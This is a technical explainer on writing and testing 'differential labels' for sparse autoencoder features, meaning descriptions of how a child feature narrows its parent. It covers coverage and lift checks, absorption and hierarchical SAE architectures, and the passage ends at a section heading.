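# Differential labels for sparse autoencoder features: writing and testing descriptions of how a child feature narrows its parent

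## What a differential label is and why ordinary labels miss the difference

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature (or "latent" in many papers), and it often responds to one recognisable kind of text, such as Arabic script or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. An SAE can have millions of features, too many to describe by hand, so researchers usually have a second language model write a short description, or label, for each one.

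SAEs with larger dictionaries tend to replace one broad feature with several narrower ones. The broad feature is the parent, the narrower ones are its children, and children of the same parent are siblings. A differential label describes what distinguishes the texts that activate a child from the other texts that activate its parent. "Differential label" is a descriptive phrase rather than a standard term. No published study appears to have written and tested such labels for whole families of features, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments with its parts.

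### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called the activation vector. The entries of that vector, called neurons, are hard to interpret individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

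An SAE is an attempt to undo that packing. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector $x$ and computes one number for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a learned matrix, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The result $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation, and the feature fires on a token when this number is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector from the activations:

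$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following sum small:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the vector. The second grows with the total activation, so it pushes most features to zero on any given token, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) drop the second term and enforce sparsity directly with a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the others to zero.

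An SAE's width is its number of features, which the researcher picks before training. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons. About a year later, Gao and colleagues reached 16 million features on GPT-4, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Even so, fewer than 300 of those features fired on an average token.

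### How a broad feature splits

A wider SAE has some new features, but it also has finer versions of old ones. The best-known example, from Bricken and colleagues, involves base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) recounts that a smaller SAE had one base64 feature, while a larger one had separate features for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives a simpler example, in which a feature for words that begin with L splits into one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter.

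The change also appears across whole dictionaries. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes a series that doubles in width from about 16,000 to 524,000 features, and the typical feature fires less often as width grows. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of 30 to 10,000 features on a tiny model of children's stories and saw broad concepts split into special cases. They also cite a finding that when the dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the features in the larger SAE represent new concepts. The rest more sparsely represent concepts that the smaller SAE already captured.

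Training an SAE for sparsity can remove general features from its dictionary. Suppose an SAE has one feature for punctuation marks in general and another for commas, so that every comma activates both. If the comma feature's direction also included the "punctuation" part, the SAE could rebuild the same vector with a single active feature and a lower sparsity penalty. Given enough width, training can do this for periods and question marks as well, until the general punctuation feature is gone. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the language model may still use the general concept. Labellers therefore often have to take a parent and its children from two SAEs of different widths. In other cases, the parent remains in the wide SAE but no longer fires on inputs where a child fires instead, which researchers call absorption.

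A split can arise from the training objective alone, so a wider SAE that separates commas from periods may or may not have found a distinction that the language model makes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show this in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* with data from two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions, where there were exactly two true features to find. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a lower combined error and penalty than the best possible dictionary of two. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* argues more generally that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies.

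This matters for differential labels because a split that comes from the objective may have no difference worth naming. Shi and colleagues also studied GPT-2 small on a task where the model has to track which of two positions a name occupies. They report that this two-way distinction was spread across at least ten features. Each fired on a small set of prompts, the sets hardly overlapped, and no one could see what the prompts in a set had in common. An explainer asked for the difference between two such features would very likely invent one, so a sound procedure must allow for giving no label.

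### The usual labelling pipeline

Most automatic labelling derives from a method that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL and then test that description. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the method to SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025), and their version is a good example of how automatic labelling works.

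First they ran a language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature fired. From these records they extracted contexts, short passages with the firing tokens marked. They used Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer, the language model that writes the labels, and showed it 40 activating contexts of 32 tokens each for every feature. Finally, they gave each label to a scorer, also a language model, which had to predict where the feature fires in contexts the explainer had not seen.

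The explainer is prompted to write a concise description of the text features that are "common in the examples". One worked example in the prompt marks the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is that the feature responds to common idioms in text with positive sentiment. The prompt includes no text on which the feature does not activate. A child feature's activating contexts all share whatever makes them contexts of the parent, and that is usually the most conspicuous thing they have in common.

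Three ways of scoring a label recur in this literature.

Simulation is the original scoring method of Bills and colleagues. The scorer reads the label and a passage and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Few of the first labels scored well. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons reached a score of 0.8.

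In detection, the scorer reads the label and a handful of whole contexts, some activating and some not, and judges whether each one activates the feature. It does not have to find the token that made the feature fire, so detection takes much less compute than simulation. Paulo and colleagues could therefore test 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts per feature.

In fuzzing, the scorer again sees a handful of contexts, but each has some tokens marked with delimiters. In some contexts, the wrong tokens are marked. The scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.

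Detection and fuzzing scores can disagree sharply, and Paulo and colleagues report a case that resembles the problem with parent and child features. A feature in Gemma 2 9B had the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", plus a remark about tone. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The label described the tokens well enough but missed the context. The scorer could recognise the right sort of verb once someone had marked it, but it could not tell from the label alone in which passages such a verb would activate the feature, and it accepted passages that did not activate it.

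### Why a high score can hide a missing difference

The standard example of an over-broad label involves a neuron that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". Leo Gao found it during the work of Bills and colleagues, and was also the first on that project to notice that the explanations were too broad. Gao and colleagues later wrote that a description covering every instance of "stop" gets a high simulation score for this neuron. They expected this kind of failure to get worse as SAEs grow and features become more specific.

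In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, an open research group, considers a hypothetical feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has high recall, meaning that it accepts nearly all the activating texts, but low precision, meaning that many of the texts it accepts do not activate the feature. The label "stop after don't" has high precision but misses every "won't stop". EleutherAI describes simulation as biased toward recall, since a scorer could mark "stop" in every passage and still get a high correlation.

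Detection rarely catches a label that is too broad when the non-activating texts in the test are drawn at random from the corpus, as they ordinarily are. Suppose a parent fires in one context in a thousand and the child's label merely repeats the parent's. The label correctly accepts all of the child's contexts. Among 100 random non-activating contexts, it wrongly accepts 0.1 on average, so it gets a perfect score in about nine tests out of ten. Paulo and colleagues likewise note that random non-activating text cannot show whether a feature fires on a token in a specific context or on that token in general, because the token hardly ever appears in such text.

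EleutherAI also tried harder negatives. For each feature, the researchers found the ten features with the most similar directions and used the texts that most strongly activated those neighbours as the non-activating examples. Balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of activating texts accepted and the share of non-activating texts rejected) fell from over 80% to roughly chance. It recovered as the neighbours became less similar.

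That is the most direct evidence that ordinary labels miss fine distinctions, but the size of the drop is unreliable. Similar features often fire on the same text, and the researchers did not remove such cases. Some of the supposed negatives must therefore have activated the feature under test, and even a perfect label would have been scored as wrong on them. Features with nearby directions are also not necessarily siblings. Still, the result agrees with other work. Feldhus and Kopf describe over-broad, generic summaries as a known tendency of these explainers, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even in the labels to which the GPT-4 pipeline assigned the highest confidence.

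### An invented family

The running example extends the "stop" case, which was a single neuron, to an invented family of features. No one has reported an SAE with exactly these features.

| Role | Fires on | Invented context |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | the word "stop" | all three of the contexts below |
| Child | "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | The neighbour's dog won't stop barking. |
| First sibling | "stop" in "bus stop" | We met at the bus stop by the mill. |
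| Second sibling | "stop" as a command to stop | Stop the car and let me out. |

"The word stop" is a fair label for the parent but useless for the child, although an ordinary pipeline could well produce it for the child and score it highly. "Stop used as a verb" is better because it excludes the noun in "bus stop", but it still includes commands such as "Stop!" A differential label for the child would be "comes after don't or won't".

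### The definition

Let $P$ be the set of contexts that activate the parent and $C$ the set that activate the child. Assume for the moment that $C$ lies inside $P$. The parent-only contexts, $P \setminus C$, activate the parent but not the child. In the invented family, these include the bus stops and the commands. As in detection, treat a label as a rule that accepts some contexts and rejects others.

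An ordinary label has to accept the contexts in $C$ and reject all other text. A differential label, with $D$ for the set of contexts it accepts, has to satisfy

$$D \cap P = C$$

Among the contexts that activate the parent, a correct differential label applies only to those that also activate the child. It doesn't matter whether the label applies to text that doesn't activate the parent. For example, "comes after don't or won't" also applies to "don't worry", but this is not an error because "don't worry" does not activate the parent.

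A perfect ordinary label would make a differential label unnecessary, because it would accept $C$ and nothing else, and so would reject the parent-only contexts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* holds labels to this standard and treats each one as a claim that the neuron fires on all and only the texts that refer to some concept. In practice, though, parent-only contexts are such a tiny part of the text outside $C$ that a label can wrongly accept all of them with almost no effect on its score on a random sample. A differential label makes these mistakes count by keeping the comparison within $P$. There, the same ordinary label accepts everything and scores exactly 0.5 in balanced accuracy, the same as a coin toss.

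A differential label works like part of a traditional definition, which names a genus (the wider class a thing belongs to) and a difference (what distinguishes it from the rest of that class). For example, a square is a rectangle (genus) with four equal sides (difference). The difference alone does not define a square, since a rhombus also has four equal sides. In the description "the word stop, where it comes after don't or won't", the parent's label, "the word stop", supplies the genus, and the differential label supplies the difference. A reader needs both, so a bad parent label spoils the full description of the child, however good the difference is.

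*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical scheme related to this one. It treats a feature as the set of inputs that activate it, and borrows from formal concept analysis the pairing of an extent (a set of things) with an intent (the attributes those things share). Adding an attribute to the intent either shrinks the extent or leaves it unchanged, and adding a difference to a genus has the same effect.

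One of their measurements is relevant to which side of the split a label should describe. They looked for simple rules to describe combinations of features in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. A rule fitted well in 31% of cases for the tokens on which two features both fired, but in only 1 to 4% for the tokens on which one fired and the other did not. This measurement did not test labels in ordinary English, and the pairs were not necessarily parents and children. Still, the gap is large, and the "stop" family suggests a possible reason. The parent-only contexts are whatever remains once the child's are removed, including both bus stops and commands, and they may have nothing in common except the word itself. An explainer should therefore see those contexts for contrast, but its label should describe the child.

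## Checking that the family can bear a differential label

The definition of a differential label assumes that the child's contexts are a subset of the parent's. In real SAEs this is often false. An ordinary SAE also does not indicate which features belong together. Before writing a prompt, a labeller must determine which feature is the parent, which other features are its children, and how much of the child's firing overlaps with the parent's. Mistakes here are hard to notice later because an explainer can invent a difference even between unrelated features.

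### Coverage and the base rate

The usual measure of containment is coverage, the share of a child's activations on which the parent also fires. For a parent $p$ and a child $c$, counted over the tokens $x$ in a large sample of text, it is

$$\text{coverage}(p, c) = \frac{\#\{x : f_p(x) > 0 \text{ and } f_c(x) > 0\}}{\#\{x : f_c(x) > 0\}}$$

The count should use tokens, because counting whole contexts inflates it. Suppose a parent fires on a random 5% of tokens. It will fire at least once in about 81% of 32-token contexts, so it will seem to cover that share of any child's contexts, although it fires on only 5% of the child's tokens.

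Even when measured on tokens, coverage is misleading if the parent fires often. A parent that fires on 60% of all tokens will also fire on about 60% of the tokens where an unrelated child fires. Dividing coverage by the parent's overall firing rate corrects for this. The result, called lift, is about 1 for unrelated features.

The table shows three candidate parents for the "stop after don't or won't" feature from the invented family. This child feature fires on 800 tokens in the sample. The numbers are also invented.

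| Candidate parent | Share of all tokens it fires on | Child's tokens it fires on | Coverage | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 0.1% | 784 | 98% | 980 |
| An unrelated frequent feature | 60% | 480 | 60% | 1 |
| A frequent feature with no clear meaning | 20% | 800 | 100% | 5 |

Lift ranks the "stop" feature far ahead of the other candidates, whereas a labeller using coverage alone would choose the last one. Lift is limited by how often the parent fires, so a parent that fires on 60% of tokens can never have a lift above 1.7. This limit matters little, because a feature that fires on most text is a poor genus for anything.

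### Full coverage between unrelated features

The last row of the table imitates a real case. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in an SAE for GPT-2 small that fired on 20% of the test tokens. Its direction was close to the one along which the model's activations vary most, and the researchers could find no meaning in the tokens it fired on. Most of the rarer, interpretable features had perfect coverage with it, when chance alone would give coverage of about a fifth.

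Their second case involves a parent that fired much less often and responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". One of the features it covered perfectly was for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature fired only weakly on those words, but the formula counts any activation above zero. An explainer asked to contrast the two features might well answer "political terms rather than times". That label would be accurate and score well on a test, even though the political feature isn't a narrower version of the time feature.

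Both examples come from an architecture that prevents a child from firing when its assigned parent does not, which may explain some of the perfect coverage. But Cao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in an SAE without that rule, where two features each had coverage above 0.98 with the same parent but only one was related to it in meaning.

Their remedy is a second test, the reconstruction condition, which compares directions instead of firing. Let $d_p$ and $d_c$ be the directions of the parent and the child, and let $d_c^*$ be the true direction of the child's concept in the language model's activations, all scaled to length 1. The score is

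$$S(p, c) = \min(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p)$$

Each product is a cosine similarity, so the score is high only if both features point towards the child's concept. No one knows $d_c^*$, so Cao and colleagues estimate it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens. In their main experiment, a pair passes if both the parent and the child are among the five features, out of about 24,000, whose directions best match the probe.

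The test rejected the bad pairs. The feature with no clear meaning matched the probes of its supposed children very poorly, and the time feature matched the political probe much less well than it matched the probes for two genuine time features. But the probe learns from the child's firing, so the test cannot show that the language model uses the child's concept.

The reconstruction condition isn't sufficient by itself either. One of the genuine time features responded to "Monday". A feature for numerical prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched that feature's probe slightly better than the time feature did, ranking second while the time feature ranked third. Direction alone would therefore classify "Monday" as a kind of numerical prefix. The coverage test is meant to prevent this error, since the prefix feature is too narrow to contain "Monday".

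Cao and colleagues then built an SAE to satisfy both conditions. A Tree SAE assigns each child to a parent and sets the child's activation to zero wherever the parent does not fire. Its training objective also requires the general features to reconstruct the activation vector as well as they can before the finer features contribute. In samples of 100 parents per SAE, more pairs passed both tests in the Tree SAE than in the three other architectures they tried. This is partly expected, because they designed the SAE around these tests. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, which helps with labelling because siblings that rarely overlap are easier to contrast. But some assigned pairs still failed the reconstruction condition, and the SAE had many features that never fired.

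### When the parent does not fire on the child's contexts

Absorption can also make coverage too low for a genuine pair. *A is for Absorption* explains this with the word "short", one of many words that start with S. Suppose the language model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and the token "short" contains one unit of each.

1. An SAE with one feature for each direction rebuilds the token by firing both, for a total activation of 2.
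2. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same token with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The error is still zero, so training favours this cheaper solution, as it did with commas and punctuation.
3. The "short" feature now supplies the "starts with S" part as well. If the general feature also fired, the reconstruction would contain too much of it. Training therefore teaches the encoder not to fire the general feature on "short".

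The result is a feature for words that start with S, except "short". In a toy experiment with artificial data, the general concept was present in 25% of samples and the specific one in 5%, all of which also contained the general one. The SAE learned a parent that fired only when the child's concept was absent. Coverage was therefore zero for a genuine parent-child pair, lower than for two unrelated features.

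The same thing happened in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs. Its "starts with S" feature did not fire on "short", but a separate "short" feature did. The "short" feature's direction was about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the general feature's was, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much along that direction. When the researchers switched off the "short" feature, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" part from that feature, switching it off had little effect.

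The paper's main finding is that absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. All of this evidence comes from a first-letter task, which the researchers chose because spelling determines which words a feature should fire on. Most concepts have no such clear criterion, so the rate for ordinary semantic families is unknown. The first-letter rates are probably underestimates, because the measure counts a case only if the general features do not fire at all and a single other feature clearly dominates. It misses cases where the parent still fires weakly.

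Absorption damages a differential label by removing from the parent's contexts the cases a child has taken over. If that child is the one the labeller wants to describe, the overlap between $C$ and $P$ shrinks or disappears, and $D \cap P = C$ cannot hold. If it is a sibling, the parent-only contexts lose an important contrast. Suppose the "bus stop" feature in the invented family has absorbed all the bus stops. The parent-only contexts then consist of commands, and "stop in a statement" separates the child from them perfectly. The label also wrongly fits the sibling's sentence "We met at the bus stop by the mill", but the test would not expose this mistake because the parent-only contexts contain no bus stops.

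The parent's own label can also mislead. "Words that start with S" is a natural description of the general feature, but the parent does not fire on "short". If a labeller uses that description as the genus, the child's label, "a word that starts with S, namely short", is true of the text but wrongly implies that the parent fires there.

Papers on SAEs also use "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which one parent direction replaces the children. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when this is the cheaper solution. They write each child's direction as $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the direction the whole family shares, $r_i$ is a perpendicular direction peculiar to child $i$, and $\alpha$ is the size of that peculiar part. Each active feature costs a fixed penalty $\lambda$. If $k$ children are present at once, coding them separately costs $\lambda k$ and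 leaves no error. Using only the parent costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and about 0.31 for five. With only one child present there is no threshold, and using the child's own feature always gives a lower loss. This case applies to the "stop" family, since a single "stop" can hardly be part of a bus stop and a command at once. The formula matters more for families whose members occur together, where a labeller may find a parent with no children to label.

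The formula fits artificial data well. SAEs trained on such data changed over at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. For a real model, Pythia-160m, the researchers took families such as fruits from the lexical database WordNet and compared how strongly the SAE's directions matched the parent and the children. In families with a higher estimated threshold, the directions matched the parent less strongly relative to the children, as predicted. The correlations on held-out families were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Groups of randomly chosen siblings did not show these correlations.

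A different, preregistered test of which feature fired most strongly on individual prompts failed. The correlation was +0.41, where the theory predicted a negative one, largely because of differences in family size. The successful result therefore concerns only the layout of a dictionary in one small model. It doesn't show whether a particular parent fires on a particular text, so it is no substitute for measuring coverage. The comparison with random siblings is still worth copying. If a parent seems to fit a random set of features as well as it fits its supposed children, the family probably isn't real.

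### Two dictionaries or one architecture

Taking the parent from a separately trained, narrower SAE often avoids absorption, because the narrow SAE may have no feature for the special case. Bussmann and colleagues give an example from their model of children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. The smaller SAE's feature is the better parent for labelling the "Lily" feature, because it still fires on "Lily" and its other contexts provide the right contrast.

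The drawback is that someone has to match the features, and a search for the most similar parent always returns one, whether or not the two are related. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared matching after training with learning the family during training in *From Atoms to Trees*. They trained four SAEs together on Gemma 2 2B, with 2,048 to 16,384 features, and updated the links between parents and children during training. The baseline was four SAEs of the same sizes, trained separately and linked afterwards by the same similarity rule. The jointly trained families had higher coverage, and a language model shown examples from both features in a pair judged them to be a genuine parent and child more often than in the baseline.

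The training objective explains some of the gain in coverage, because it pushes each parent's output towards the sum of its children's outputs. It less easily explains the language model's judgement. Luo and colleagues also left the 20% of features with the weakest matches without a parent. They chose that figure, so it is not an estimate of how many features lack a parent, but it is sensible to allow features to have none. Even in the jointly trained SAEs, a child could fire without its parent.

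Other architectures rule that out. The H-SAE in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small SAE of 16 or 64 children to each general feature. The small SAE runs only when the general feature fires and keeps only its strongest child, so coverage is always 100% and siblings never fire together. In an H-SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one parent responds to marriage, including the Hindi word "Shaadi", and has separate children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

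The H-SAE is also the closest match to a definition by genus and difference. In an ordinary SAE, the direction of a "corgi" feature may contain all of "dog", whereas in an H-SAE the parent supplies "dog" and the child adds only what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. Muchane and colleagues measured less absorption in H-SAEs than in standard SAEs, although some features remained hard to interpret.

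With these architectures, the labeller doesn't have to find a family, but other checks become necessary. The architecture guarantees coverage for every assigned pair, including unrelated ones, so coverage is no longer evidence that the two features are related. The labeller has to use the reconstruction condition instead, or at least read the contexts. A child also has any gaps its parent has, since it cannot fire where the parent fails to. Because an H-SAE keeps the strongest child even when none fits, a child can fire weakly on text that has little to do with it, as Muchane and colleagues saw when they applied the method to single words. A labeller should therefore set a minimum activation before counting a context as the child's.

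A child feature in an H-SAE isn't always a kind of its parent. One parent responds to the San Francisco Bay Area and has a child for Stanford, which is a place in the region, not a type of region. Such a child can still have a differential label, but the wording has to fit that part-whole relation.

The choice also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to explain an existing SAE has to work with its features, because a newly trained Tree SAE or H-SAE would have different ones. For a first trial of differential labels, the built-in families are probably better, because a failure would be less likely to come from a badly matched family.

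### A decision rule

Researchers have not agreed on criteria for a meaningful feature hierarchy, as Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* The rule below is therefore a proposal. It combines the tests above, and its cut-offs are untuned starting points.

The labeller first discards very weak activations of both features, for example those below a tenth of each feature's maximum, then measures coverage and lift on the rest, using at least several hundred of the child's activations. With only 100 activations, an observed coverage of 95% is compatible with a true value from about 89% to 98%. The direction test is the reconstruction condition, with the parent among the five features that best match the child's probe.

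| Coverage | Direction test | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more, with lift of at least 10 | Passed | Label as a child |
| Lower, but with lift of at least 10 | Passed | Label as overlapping |
| Near zero | Passed | Suspect absorption and try a parent from a narrower SAE |
| Any coverage with lift below 10, except near zero | Passed or failed | Do not label differentially |
| Any | Failed | Do not label differentially |

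In an architecture that guarantees coverage, only the direction test and the lift carry information.

For a child, the original definition applies. For an overlapping feature, the comparison has to include the contexts on which only the child fires:

$$D \cap (P \cup C) = C$$

The label must still apply to all of the child's contexts and to none of the parent-only ones. When $C$ lies inside $P$, this reduces to the original definition. The full description has to change, because the parent's label no longer works as a genus. Suppose the child in the "stop" family also fires on "quit" in "he won't quit". The difference "comes after don't or won't" is still correct, but the full description "the word stop, where it comes after don't or won't" leaves out "quit". The description should say that the feature overlaps with the "stop" feature and also fires on "quit".

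The labeller can use the same formula for suspected absorption when no narrower SAE provides a better parent. In that case, the labeller should read a sample of the child's contexts to confirm that they fit the parent's label, and record that the parent does not fire on them.

The siblings are the other features that pass the same tests against the same parent. If two of them often fire on the same tokens, neither is a clean contrast for the other. A feature that passes with more than one parent needs a separate differential label for each.

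A pair can pass every test and still have too few parent-only contexts for a useful comparison. If the child fires on nearly all of the parent's tokens, the two are close to duplicates, and the few contexts where only the parent fires may be noise. With fewer than about 50 of those contexts, it is better to keep the child's ordinary label than to write a differential one. The child can also keep its ordinary label if the pair fails the tests.

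## Choosing the examples to contrast

An explainer can find a difference only if the examples in its prompt show it. Once a family has passed the checks, the labeller must choose which contexts to put in the prompt and which to hold out for testing the label. No published study appears to have compared ways of making this choice for parent and child features. The procedure below is a proposal based on selection methods that researchers have tried on single features, sometimes in image models.

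### Three pools

The child's own contexts form one pool. The parent-only contexts split into a sibling pool, where a known sibling also fires, and a remainder, where none of the parent's known children fire. The table shows all three pools for the invented "stop" family.

| Pool | Features that fire | Invented context | Wrong label that could pass without this pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Parent and child | The neighbour's dog won't stop barking. | Not applicable |
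| Sibling | Parent and a sibling | Stop the car and let me out. | "stop" in an order or a refusal |
| Remainder | Parent alone | The rain will stop by noon. | "stop" after a helping verb |

The child fires on "Don't stop now", which is an order, and on "won't stop barking", which is a kind of refusal. If the labeller leaves out the sibling pool, the explainer could answer "stop in an order or a refusal", which excludes the remainder example "The rain will stop by noon" but wrongly includes the sibling example "Stop the car". If the labeller leaves out the remainder instead, the explainer could answer "stop after a helping verb", which excludes "bus stop" and "Stop the car" but wrongly includes the sentence about rain.

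Giving the explainer the child's ordinary label instead of its contexts saves space, but it can lose the difference between the child and its parent, because the label may be no more than "the word stop".

Sibling contexts can also show that two features have no difference to name. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes "incoherent splitting", where two features divide one concept without a conceptual boundary. In its example, two features each fire on an arbitrary subset of mathematical terms. Each looks like a good mathematics feature by itself, so tests of single features miss the problem. The paper's software has a person compare activating examples from both features before judging any labels. An explainer also needs to compare examples from both features before it can report that there is no difference.

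A random draw from all the parent-only contexts can miss a rare sibling. If commands make up 3% of those contexts, ten random ones will include no commands about 74% of the time. Setting a quota for each sibling is safer. In a large family, such as an H-SAE parent with 64 children, the prompt can't fit examples from every sibling, so the labeller can draw them from only the few siblings whose directions are most similar to the child's.

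Delisle and Tan (2026) set a precedent for this in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. For harder test cases, they used contexts in which the tested feature did not fire but a feature with a similar direction did. Requiring the tested feature to stay inactive avoids the flaw in EleutherAI's experiment with neighbouring features. Delisle and Tan used these contexts only to score labels, and the similar features were not necessarily siblings.

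### Running both dictionaries over the same text

When the parent comes from a narrower SAE, the labeller has to run both SAEs over the same tokens to sort each context into the right pool. The language model processes the text once, both encoders receive the same activation vectors, and the labeller records every position where each feature fires.

Separate lists of top examples, like those in public feature browsers, cannot replace this step, because a passage missing from the parent's list may still have activated the parent, only less strongly than the listed passages did.

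*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares features from two GPT-2 SAEs, one with 768 features and one with 1,536, by how similar their directions are and how similarly they fire. For pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, one measure accounts for 87% of the variation in the other. A labeller could therefore use directions to find likely related features quickly. But even when two directions match closely, the labeller cannot tell from them which contexts make the parent fire but not the child.

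The sample also has to be large, because narrow features fire rarely. A sample with enough examples of a parent can have too few of many of its children. With an SAE of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 30% of the features in a layer fired no more than 200 times in their 10-million-token sample, and 15% never fired. In an SAE with about 16,000 features, only around 10% fired fewer than 200 times.

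The choice of text also affects how often features fire. When Paulo and colleagues switched to a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, the share of features in the larger SAE that fired fewer than 200 times fell from 30% to 15%, and only 1% never fired.

### Strong and weak activations

The same feature can get very different labels depending on whether the explainer sees only its strongest activations or a sample of all of them. Paulo and colleagues give two examples that point in opposite directions. The labels in the table are shortened.

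| Feature | Examples the explainer saw | Label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Strongest | Something that separates, shields or protects | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffer | Whole range | Buffers, zones and cushions, but also "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Strongest | Food, leftovers, and eating, serving or storing food | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Words near prepositions, articles and signs of possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

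For the buffer feature, the strongest examples produced a sensible label that left out much of what the feature responds to. For the food feature, the weaker examples obscured the pattern, and the explainer described grammar instead. Across the more than 500 features in the test set, the difference was small on average, with a median detection score of 0.72 for the strongest examples and 0.74 for examples spread evenly over the range of activation strengths. Labels written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting non-activating text but missed more of the weak activations.

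The buffer case shows how sampling can hide the difference between a parent and its child. If a parent behaved like that feature and its child fired only on literal buffers, an explainer given only the parent's strongest examples would give the parent the child's label. A differential label would then seem to have nothing to add. The labeller should therefore write the parent's label from examples across its whole activation range.

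Some child features may fire on the same kind of content as their parents, but only when it is more intense. For example, a parent might fire on complaints of every kind and its child only on furious ones. If the furious complaints in the sample happen to be mostly about airlines, an explainer could easily label the child "complaints about airlines".

A simple check can show whether the child's contexts differ from the parent-only contexts mainly in how strongly the parent fires. The labeller repeatedly draws one context of each kind at random and records how often the parent fires more strongly on the child's. If the result is near 50%, the parent's strength does not distinguish the two groups. If it is near 100%, the child does little more than mark the parent's strong activations. The right label may then describe a difference of degree, such as "the angrier complaints", and if no such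 description fits, it is better to give no label. A result well below 50% may be a sign of partial absorption, in which the parent fires only weakly where the child fires.

For children between these extremes, the labeller can balance the parent's activation strength across child and parent-only contexts so that it doesn't mislead the explainer. One way is to sort all the family's contexts into five groups by the parent's activation, then draw equal numbers of each kind from each group. The balanced sample has to exclude groups that contain only one kind.

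Using only the examples with the most extreme activations can make labels worse. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) labelled SAE features in image models and varied the minimum activation for the examples they showed. For synthetic faces, raising the cut-off from the 10th to the 80th percentile improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 59.3% to 65.0%. But for tissue slides and satellite images, the best cut-offs were the 40th and 50th percentiles, and using only the most extreme examples gave clearly worse labels. They point out that a feature for pale staining may activate most strongly on an empty slide, which is not a useful example.

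Delisle and Tan used a reasonable compromise for text. They showed the explainer up to ten of a feature's strongest contexts, plus five from each quarter of its activation range. This gives up to 30 contexts, which is probably enough. When Paulo and colleagues varied the number of examples, the median detection score rose from 0.71 with 10 examples to 0.74 with 40, and did not improve further with 60.

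### Matched negatives

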